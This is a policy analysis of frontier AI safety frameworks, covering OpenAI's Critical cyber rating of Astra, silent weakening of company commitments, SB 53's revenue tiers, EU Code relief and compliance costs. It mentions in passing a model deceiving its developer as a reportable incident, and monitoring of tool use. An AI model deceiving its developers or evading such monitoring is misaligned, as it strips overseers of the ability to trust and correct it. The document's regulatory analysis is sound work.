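On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

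One browser and one operating system are a small sample of "many" critical systems. OpenAI may well be right, and classifying a model too high is safer than too low. But another company with the same evidence and threshold could have waited for more tests.

OpenAI would have had a reason to wait, because crossing a threshold brings added restrictions and monitoring. The company limited access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities and extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors.

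Also in September, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1, the lower of its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Readers can't rank the two models from these findings, because one is about cyberattacks and the other about weapons. They can still compare whether each company reached a decision, which version of its framework it used, what evidence it published and which safeguards followed.

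Findings about the same hazard are more useful. The Future of Life Institute's comparison includes three from 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 under its High classification for biological and chemical risks, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, and Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't reached CBRN uplift level 1. The OpenAI and Anthropic decisions are reasonably comparable because their thresholds are so similar. The Google finding is harder to interpret because its threshold depends on both what the model can do and a forecast of how much harm would follow.

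Comparing one company's findings over time can also be misleading. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in June 2026, according to a changelog that Zhu reproduces. To compare a finding from May with one from September, a reader would need to know whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to reach. The changelog gives only the revision's purpose, which was to "better track the threat model of concern".

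### Attempts to score the frameworks

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve published frameworks. All twelve contained deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Only nine contained capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven had a commitment to bring out a model's full ability in tests.

METR doesn't rank the companies, but its lists make it easy to count how many of the nine elements each one has. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine, while xAI has six and Cohere four. Counting elements identifies gaps in a framework but doesn't measure its quality well. For example, G42 ties with OpenAI even though G42's cyber threshold is only a few words long.

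Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the same number of companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Zhu calls this the most thorough assessment so far. It measures how good each framework is at one point in time and lists changes between versions for only two companies.

The Future of Life Institute's safety index grades companies on their frameworks and also on what they do, such as whether they report substantive tests for dangerous capabilities. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures whether developers disclose various kinds of information about their models. According to Zhu, the index showed that transparency improved at first and then declined. A company could score well on this index by disclosing a lot about its business and training data, even if its danger thresholds were vague.

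These differences produce conflicting rankings. The Seoul Commitment Tracker graded Anthropic above the other leading developers, but Anthropic ties with five others on METR's elements. Microsoft has all nine of those elements and Naver, a South Korean company, has only five, yet Microsoft was worse than Naver at telling readers what it had changed in its latest framework. Each of these results may be right, but a regulator shouldn't average them into one score.

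The rankings also go out of date quickly. Since METR published its comparison in December 2025, at least six of the twelve companies have revised their frameworks. Zhu recommends that researchers state which version of a framework they scored and score the framework again after each revision.

### How often companies change their promises silently

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every available version of the twelve companies' frameworks. Seven companies had published at least two versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, such as a promise to run a certain test or delay a release.

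A change to a commitment is material if it alters the commitment's scope, threshold or trigger, who is involved, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Changing "we will test" to "we may test" is material, but moving the sentence to another page isn't.

Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about each change. If the account identified the change and its direction, Zhu coded it as announced. If it named only the general subject, such as "updated security commitments", the change was partly announced. Otherwise, it was silent. The study calculates two rates:

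Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

Lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
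| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| **All eight** | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** | **64%** | **30%** |

Companies failed to identify 64 percent of material changes clearly. They gave no indication at all of 30 percent.

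The other four pairs belong to xAI. Zhu excludes xAI's 88 material changes from both rates because the company published no account of any revision to check them against. If these changes were counted as silent, the strict rate would be about 71 percent and the lenient rate about 43 percent.

The rates also depend on how finely the study divides the text. If a company weakens three related promises and its changelog mentions only one, counting each promise separately gives a strict rate of two thirds, but counting the section as one unit gives zero. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

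Longer explanations didn't clearly help. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words and a strict rate of 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had 358 words and a rate of 48 percent. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates, but Microsoft's account had six items and the highest rate. This pattern is weak evidence because there are only eight pairs.

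Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to justify material changes. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three pairs completed before then and 67 percent for the five completed afterward. Eight pairs are too few to tell whether the law had any effect, but there is no sign that it made accounts clearer.

### The direction of the changes

Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, companies weakened, removed or moved 230, or 75 percent. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta's latest revision. Including them lowers the share to about 48 percent. The study therefore shows that existing commitments usually got weaker when they changed materially, but not that the frameworks got weaker overall.

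On the strict count, companies made 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings silently. On the lenient count, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies were thus about equally likely to leave out either kind of change completely, but more likely to describe a weakening vaguely. For example, Google DeepMind removed "e.g. 2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up AI development, and its announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

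The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, helped with the first pass, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows. Claude models then coded all the rows three more times, and Zhu examined 249 rows where the results disagreed. No other person coded the documents independently.

Two Claude models also coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed with Zhu almost completely on which changes were material, but their agreement on whether companies had announced them was too low, by a common standard, to support even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

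The review of disputed rows lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67 to 64 percent, but cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent. The strict rate is therefore more reliable. Anthropic makes the models that helped with the coding and is also one of the companies in the study, so a second human coder would be particularly valuable. The results show no obvious sign that the models favored Anthropic, since the share of weakened promises falls from 75 to 67 percent when Zhu leaves the company out.

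The study also measures only changes to a framework's text. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, but the company now follows rules that go beyond it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and then to public release. Someone who read only the framework would miss this change, which in this case was toward more caution.

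### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes, in which Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. The company explained at length that it was loosening promises to act alone, which it considered unrealistic while competitors made no similar promises, but it was much less clear about which promises it meant.

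The table below gives five of the changes. Effective compute is a measure of training computation that also takes account of better methods.

| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Direction | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training if a model needs ASL-3 security that isn't ready | Delay development if needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead | Weaker | Announced |
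| Delete model weights as a security measure in certain cases | Nothing | Removed | Announced as part of a group |
| Assess a model fully after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Weaker | New schedule announced, but not the end of the old trigger |
| Keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | Nothing | Removed | Not mentioned |
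| Plan security audits, including tests by renowned outside experts | Regular tests and independent reviews, in the separate compliance framework | Moved | Not mentioned |

The fourth row matters for comparisons of cyber thresholds, because that list was where version 2.2 dealt with cyber operations.

The EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that a general explanation can satisfy both this rule and SB 53's duty to justify changes, and proposes also requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A table like the one above, extended to all 86 changes, would meet that requirement. It would be long, but the company already has both versions of the framework and knows what it meant to change.

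Anthropic publishes a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for most of its revisions, but not for this one. Redlines are useful but don't replace a list of changes. In the redline for version 3.1, six of the 15 marked passages were minor edits, and the other nine contained the five material changes. For two of those changes, Anthropic did not say publicly whether the promise had become stronger or weaker.

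The best rule would require both a redline showing every edit and a list of material changes. Companies would still decide which changes to call material and might describe a weakening as a clarification, but an outsider could use the redline to find omissions from the list. The rule should also cover edits made without a new version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced this way. In one, Meta narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the most advanced ones.

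Companies should also keep old versions online. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework, so readers can't check its description of the changes against them.

### Common thresholds or companies' own

Letting companies set their own thresholds has advantages beyond their better knowledge of the models. A company that discovers a new danger can add a threshold immediately. Microsoft argues that its qualitative thresholds are more flexible while understanding of these risks is still developing. If a regulator chose one threshold for everyone and got it wrong, every company would be using the wrong threshold.

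But companies also have an incentive to set their thresholds high, and some of their promises depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk from models competitors have already released. Anthropic's promise to delay development applies only while it is ahead. One careless developer could therefore give all three a reason to relax their safeguards.

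A common threshold with required safeguards would reduce this problem because the careless developer would have to meet it too. But it wouldn't help with developers outside the regulator's reach. The Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

OpenAI now wants common limits. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, OpenAI also called on developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each shared threshold, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна, 2026).

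Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematics problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the last model.

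Perplexity would be a poor threshold for a particular hazard, although it is easy to measure and doesn't require anyone to build a dangerous test. A model could become much better at cyberattacks without becoming much better at predicting text overall. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to tasks, and that letting a model reason for longer improves its abilities but not its perplexity. OpenAI also calculated its figures on its own internal code, so another company couldn't compare its models without a shared set of texts.

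Regulators could start with common levels for reporting only. Companies would keep their own thresholds for deciding on safeguards, but every model report would also place the model on a short public scale for each hazard, such as this one:

| Level | Biological weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps someone with basic training make a known agent | Carries out a full attack on a poorly defended network |
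| 2 | Helps an expert make a dangerous new agent | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in well-defended systems with expert guidance |
| 3 | Completes the process without human help | Does the same without guidance |

For each level, the company would answer "reached", "not reached" or "could not rule it out", and say which of its own thresholds was closest. A badly drafted level would produce confusing reports but wouldn't stop a release or leave a dangerous model without safeguards. If the levels worked well for a few years, lawmakers could require minimum safeguards for models that reach them.

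Companies would still disagree about borderline cases, so the regulator would need to publish worked examples. Astra would be a good one, because the regulator would have to decide whether breaking into one browser and one operating system is enough to put a model at level 3.

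## Setting duties by the size and risk of the firm

A common danger scale would help readers only if every developer of a frontier model had to use it. SB 53 requires much less of developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, even if their models took as much computation to train as a large company's. These developers have fewer questions to answer and can answer them in less depth. Small developers don't need to answer in the same depth as large ones, but one set of definitions and core questions can serve developers of any size.

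### What SB 53 asks of a smaller developer

A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must provide only the seven basic facts about its model and reports of critical safety incidents. AGORA's text of the law does not require such a developer to assess catastrophic risk.

Readers can learn which languages a small lab's model supports, but not whether anyone tested its ability to help someone make a weapon. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't help, because the lab can say nothing about that risk.

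The missing assessment also makes incidents harder to report. One kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a developer that never assessed the risk would struggle to recognize an increase.

The legislature explained in the law's findings that it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a good reason to exempt a small company with an ordinary model, but the computing threshold already does so. The revenue threshold mainly benefits small companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and many of those aren't behind the frontier.

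According to another finding, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and more legislation may then be necessary. But smaller companies don't have to produce the risk assessments that would show when their models had begun to pose that risk.

*SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, observed that model cards vary so much in detail that some models can falsely appear safer than others. The law's two tiers, which require different report contents, add to that variation.

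### How the revenue line works

The threshold was initially $100 million. An earlier California State Assembly analysis explained that this level would avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September 2025 the threshold had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among the changes made to address opposition and doesn't tie it to any estimate of risk or cost.

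According to Cooley, New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computation for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended act replaced this test with California's revenue threshold. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a note on the enacted law by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that Illinois uses the same threshold.

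The states differ more in the duties they add for large developers. Under the New York State Senate's text, only large developers must file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that supervises them. New York also exempts academic research by accredited colleges and universities in the state. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires large developers to undergo yearly audits, a duty that begins 90 days after a company first qualifies as large.

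MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports the shared state framework as the basis for a de facto national standard. The $500 million threshold could therefore spread before there is evidence from any state of how well it works.

All three states count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. A large group therefore can't avoid the upper tier by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary. But the laws don't define "control". A technology company that owns 30 percent of a lab and supplies all its chips may have a lot of influence over the lab without legally controlling it, so its revenue might not count.

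The test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue. A developer with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until January 2028, so it could release a model in December 2027 without publishing a risk assessment.

The bigger problem is that revenue measures sales, while a new AI lab may be funded by investors. A lab that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, on chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations per second, needs 5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 139 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $278 million. A lab with $200 million in annual revenue would have spent more than that on one model.

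Some companies have a lot of money and hardly any sales. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Such a company could train a frontier model and still be in the lower tier, although New York's original spending test would probably have covered it.

SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to recommend updates so that "large frontier developer" applies to "well-resourced" developers. A threshold based on either revenue or spending would fit that purpose better than one based on revenue alone. Anthropic suggested a similar threshold in its 2025 transparency proposal, with examples of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research and development or capital investment. But private companies seldom publish their spending, so outsiders would have even more trouble checking which tier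 a developer belonged to.

### Four designs and their supporters

California's vetoed SB 1047 came close to setting one standard for all frontier developers. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, whatever the developer's revenue. The argument for this design is that if a model can help make a pathogen, it is equally dangerous whoever trained it. Readers would also get the same documents from every developer. But a company with 50 employees would have to file as much paperwork as one with 50,000, and might have to take people away from testing to write it.

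All three states deal with this problem by tiering duties by firm size. Writing a framework costs a small company a much larger share of its revenue, and the richest companies can afford the most training. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it exempted smaller companies, which Anthropic considered less likely to develop powerful models. Its support is more credible because it endorsed duties that it would bear and some smaller rivals would avoid, although it already followed many of the practices and so had less to lose.

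The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and CCIA, argued instead for rules based on "model risk, not developer size". CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) repeats the argument that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. Under such rules, a developer with ten employees would have to file a detailed report if its model were dangerous, while a huge company would have to report very little about a harmless one.

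The trade groups' main example, DeepSeek, is weak support for their case against the revenue line. Its latest models at the time were below the computing threshold, so California wouldn't have required a report on them even without the revenue line. The groups had also opposed SB 1047, which had no revenue line, so it's unclear whether they would have accepted a version of SB 53 that treated all developers alike.

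When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he made a related argument that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. His objection was mainly about the size of the models, not the size of the companies. It applies at least as strongly to SB 53, which he signed a year later, because that law kept the computing threshold and added a revenue threshold.

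Some evidence supports his concern. The committee's analysis describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. A list of molecules is far from a weapon, but the system was specialized and tiny compared with frontier models, so no change to the revenue threshold would bring it under SB 53.

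When tiers depend only on model risk, somebody must assess a model's risk before anyone knows its tier. If low-risk models don't need a risk report, a developer can avoid the report by deciding, without publishing its evidence, that its model is low-risk.

Duties can vary between developers and still produce reports that can be compared on basic questions, if every covered developer answers those questions and those with more resources or more dangerous models provide more detail. Under the EU AI Act, for example, all providers of general-purpose models owe some documentation, and providers of models with systemic risk also owe safety assessments. SB 53 also sets common duties and adds to them for some developers, but the common duties cover almost nothing about risk.

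The main difficulty with this design is choosing the core questions. There must be enough of them to give readers more than another list of languages and release dates, but not so many that the core becomes one standard for all firms.

### Regulating the company as a whole

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that regulation focus mainly on companies instead of models. They suggest the rules could apply to companies that spend a large amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year.

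Many dangers depend on how a company operates. The same security team protects all its model weights, and the same managers decide who can use an unreleased model. Company-level duties also continue between releases, so they apply without anyone having to decide whether an update is a "substantial modification". SB 53 already works this way in part, because one framework covers all of a company's frontier models and the internal-use summaries don't depend on a release.

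*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) was more skeptical. According to the passage that the trade groups quoted to the committee, thresholds based on a company's general characteristics can miss small developers of risky models and cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 mostly avoids the second problem. A retailer with $50 billion in revenue, for example, has no duties until it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, which is well beyond experimenting.

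Basing the threshold on AI spending reduces the first problem but doesn't remove it, since a lab can't easily train a frontier model without spending a lot. The California report warned specifically about customary measures that ignore the particular features of the AI industry.

Company-level reports suit matters such as security, governance and internal use, but they can't replace reports on individual models. If a company published a single report covering all ten of its models, readers might learn that its testing was generally careful without learning which model had nearly reached a danger threshold.

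### Relief in the EU Code

The EU's safety chapter makes allowances for small companies and for models that resemble a model already assessed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its recitals that small and medium-sized companies, and "small mid-caps", should have simpler ways to comply where this is proportionate. They may be exempt from some reporting commitments. The Code's commitment on Model Reports lets these companies give less detail to the extent their size and capacity make this necessary.

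Under the Commission's general definitions, a medium-sized company has fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance-sheet total of up to €43 million. For a small mid-cap, the limits are 750 employees and either €150 million in turnover or a balance-sheet total of €129 million. A lab that can afford a frontier training run will often be too big for either category.

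The Code is better for readers than SB 53 because small companies still have to cover the same subjects. In Samwald and colleagues' text, for example, any company that signs must confirm its framework within four weeks after notifying the Commission of its model and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The company must also estimate in the framework when it will reach its next tier of risk. The text of these measures makes no exception for small companies.

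The other kind of relief depends on risk. A model can qualify as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been through the process. Broadly, the company must expect the new model to have no materially different way of causing harm, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would make the new model riskier.

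*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, most of the work concerns Opus. Besides the exemption from public summaries, companies can skip outside evaluation of qualifying models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

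This is a more sensible basis for relief than revenue, because the company has to produce some evidence about the model to get it. For instance, a small model specialized in biology couldn't qualify if it scored higher than the reference model on biological tests.

The relief can still mislead someone comparing companies. Two companies' small models may each be as safe as their own company's flagship, yet differ greatly from each other in safety. Every report that uses this provision should therefore name the reference model and give scores for both it and the small model.

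### Four companies under both systems

The four invented companies below show how the thresholds work together. Assume that each has signed the Code and released its model in the EU and the three states, and that all the state duties have taken effect. The companies could be based anywhere, because the state laws reach developers elsewhere whose models are accessible to users in those states, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

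| Company | Annual revenue | Training operations | Owed under the state laws | Owed under the EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $60 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Framework, model report with risk summaries, internal-use summaries and incident reports; yearly audit in Illinois | Framework, Model Report and incident reports |
| Birch | $200 million | 2 × 10^26 | Seven basic facts and incident reports | Same documents as Alder, possibly in less detail |
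| Cedar, a lab identical to Birch but owned by a group with $30 billion in revenue | $200 million for the lab | 2 × 10^26 | Same as Alder | Same as Alder |
| Dune | $2 billion | 8 × 10^25 | Nothing | Same as Alder |

Birch counts as small under California's rules but probably not under Europe's. Unless a euro is worth more than $1.33, Birch's revenue exceeds €150 million, and it would count as a small mid-cap only if it had fewer than 750 employees and a balance-sheet total of no more than €129 million. Cedar gets no relief, because the European definitions also depend on who owns a company.

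The four companies make six pairs:

| Pair | What the public can compare from the US reports | What the EU's AI Office can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Alder and Cedar | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Full reports |
| Alder and Birch | Seven basic facts | Full reports, with possible gaps in Birch's |
| Birch and Cedar | Seven basic facts | Full reports, with possible gaps in Birch's |
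| Dune and any of the others (three pairs) | Nothing | Full reports, with possible gaps in Birch's |

Only one of the six pairs, Alder and Cedar, has comparable information about risk in the US. Even that comparison would depend on whether the two companies used similar tests and thresholds.

Birch and Cedar are the most revealing pair because their models are identical. Suppose both labs find that their model gives novices some help with a dangerous pathogen, though not enough to cross a threshold. Cedar must summarize that assessment, while Birch can leave it out. The reports differ only because Cedar has a rich owner, but a reader might conclude that Birch's model was safer.

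If the group sold Cedar, the lab would probably drop into the lower tier without changing its model. It is unclear exactly when the lab would drop, because the laws count affiliates' revenue from the previous calendar year but don't specify when a company must have been an affiliate for its revenue to count.

Dune has ten times Birch's revenue and used 40 percent as much computation. If Dune trains more efficiently, its model could be just as capable as Birch's, but the state laws require nothing from it. The Carnegie Endowment observes that most duties apply only to developers that cross both the revenue and computation thresholds, which exempts large companies with efficient models as well as small companies with big models.

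The European column also weakens the argument that Birch couldn't afford to report on risk. If Birch sells its model in Europe, it must already write a framework and a Model Report for the AI Office. California could ask for a shortened public version at little extra cost to Birch.

### What reporting costs

Opponents of these laws often mention compliance costs, but there are few estimates of them. CCIA warned that mandatory audits would create "inflexible compliance costs" but gave no figure.

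Will Rinehart (2025), in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, used several language models to estimate the work that the original RAISE Act would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These are the models' guesses rather than figures from developers' accounts, and they concern a version of the law that never took effect, so they show only roughly how much work the law might require.

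At an assumed $200 per hour, the highest first-year estimate is $562,000. That is about 0.3 percent of Birch's revenue and less than 0.001 percent of Alder's. The burden on Birch is 300 times as heavy relative to its revenue, which supports some relief for small companies. But $562,000 is only about 0.2 percent of the $278 million that Birch's training run would cost, so the paperwork is unlikely to stop Birch from building the model.

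A better-documented estimate covers a different duty, setting up a quality management system for high-risk AI, such as tools for hiring or credit decisions. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated that this would cost a company between €193,000 and €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year for maintenance. A frontier developer's testing is more difficult, but the figures are in the same broad range as the cost calculated from Rinehart's hours.

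Neither estimate is much help in working out the cost of testing itself, which varies a lot. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack, with up to 100 million tokens each, would cost up to $10,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. A study in which novices spend weeks in a laboratory, with and without a model's help, would cost far more. A rule for small developers should distinguish between these two kinds of test.

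Large companies would also face less additional cost than their total compliance costs suggest. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out that much of SB 53 legally requires what the major companies already do. A newcomer would have to develop those practices from scratch.

### What other fields have learned

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets smaller listed companies disclose less to investors. In 2018 it raised the main limit from $75 million to $250 million in publicly held shares, and estimated that 966 more companies would qualify in the first year. These companies can generally provide two years of audited income statements instead of three and report the pay of fewer executives.

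The SEC let small companies file less detailed reports but kept the accounting rules the same, so an investor can compare a small company's profit with a large one's for any year that both report. SB 53's lower tier is more like letting small companies leave out their profits.

Letting smaller firms disclose less doesn't always save them as much money as lawmakers hope. The 2012 JOBS Act let companies with revenue below $1 billion disclose less when they first sold shares to the public. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017), in *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public*, found no reduction in these companies' direct costs, such as legal and accounting fees. Their shares were also more underpriced when first sold, perhaps because investors wanted a discount for having less information. Market conditions also changed after 2012, so the Act may not explain the whole difference.

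A sharp threshold can also change how companies behave. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) studied companies that avoided some requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial controls, because the public held less than $75 million of their shares. Compared with similar companies, those with an incentive to stay small invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders.

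Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found unusually many companies just below several size thresholds that trigger disclosure and governance rules. From this bunching, they estimated that such rules cost the median listed company 4.1 percent of its market value. The estimate covers many rules together and depends on the assumption that companies' efforts to stay below a threshold reflect what the rules would cost them.

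AI developers probably won't hold down their revenue in the same way. A lab growing from $400 million to $1 billion is unlikely to turn away customers to save half a million dollars in paperwork. Brookings reports concerns that companies might instead stop training just below 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold. These methods are more plausible because a developer chooses the length of a training run and can negotiate how much control an investor gets.

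The EU's sustainability rules show the risk of requiring too much reporting from too many companies. A 2022 directive would have extended environmental and social reporting from about 11,700 companies to about 50,000. In February 2025, the Commission proposed exempting about 80 percent of the companies covered by the directive. In December, negotiators agreed to cover only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. EFRAG, the body that drafts the reporting standards, also proposed cutting the mandatory data points by 61 percent.

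The companies still covered will use common standards, so readers can compare them. But readers lose the mandatory reports of the others, including some that pollute heavily. With tens of thousands of companies, the savings may justify this loss. Frontier AI is very different. Brookings estimates that only five to eight companies meet SB 53's tests for a large developer. (Its claim that no model had yet crossed the computing threshold conflicts with the Carnegie Endowment's account of outside estimates, so the count is approximate.)

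If a dozen companies build frontier models and the law exempts three, the exemption saves those three some work but leaves a quarter of the developers out of any comparison. Regulators should therefore reduce companies' work by asking fewer questions rather than by exempting companies from the important ones.

Investors can also protect themselves from a secretive company by refusing to buy its shares or demanding a lower price. People who might be harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack cannot protect themselves in these ways from the model's developer, so there is less reason to let a small AI company withhold information than to let a small listed company do so.

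### What small developers should be able to omit

The evidence best supports letting small developers report in less detail, less often and with lighter audit requirements, but requiring them to use the same definitions, units and core fields as everyone else.

| Part of the duty | Large frontier developer | Smaller frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and units | Common | Common |
| Core fields, such as the version tested and any thresholds reached | All | All, with "not tested" as a permitted answer |
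| Safety framework | Full account of all ten subjects | A few pages on thresholds, safeguards and who decides on a release |
| Test results | Detailed account of every relevant test | Short account of the main test for each hazard |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months | Once a year, or after a major change |
| Outside audit | Yearly | Only after a model reaches a danger threshold |

A firm that crosses the threshold in the last row should also lose the other reductions. If Birch's model can help a novice make a known pathogen, Birch should report in as much depth as Alder, because the danger of such a model doesn't depend on the firm's revenue. It might need a few months to prepare the longer documents, but it should publish its answers to the core fields before releasing the model.

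New York sets a precedent for flexible timing by letting a large developer use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries if the state's office agrees. The same office could approve yearly summaries for smaller developers and require more frequent ones from a lab that started using a much more capable model internally.

The strongest objection to this rule is that most of the effort in completing a core field goes into finding the answer. Alder might spend months on expert tests before reporting that its model hasn't reached a biological threshold. Birch might give its model a multiple-choice quiz one afternoon and report the same thing. The two answers would look comparable, and readers might trust Birch's report more than they should, whereas if Birch published nothing, they would at least know that they had no information.

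Part of the solution is to require developers to state the type of evidence behind each answer, such as "automated test only" or "tests by outside experts". Readers could then see that Alder and Birch had reached the same conclusion in very different ways. A public body could also run a small set of common tests on smaller developers' models, at no charge to the developers. Automated tests would cost the body little, but studies with human participants are expensive, so it would probably have to reserve them for models with worrying results.

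No state has set up such a service for small developers. Until one does, some of these developers will have to answer "not tested" for hazards they can't afford to investigate. That answer is embarrassing, but officials could use it to decide which models to test first.

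## Writing separate rules for particular hazards and industries

An answer of "not tested" is useful only if readers know which hazards the developer should have tested for. Lawmakers can organize reporting by hazard or by industry, and the two are easy to confuse.

With hazard modules, a developer sends one agency a single report with a part on each danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Industry reports come from the hospitals, banks and electricity companies that use a model, each reporting to its own regulator.

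Hazard modules suit dangers that come from what a model can do, whoever is using it, and industry reports suit harms that depend on the use. For example, if a model leaves a line out of a summary, a patient could die in a hospital, while an advertising agency may not notice the omission.

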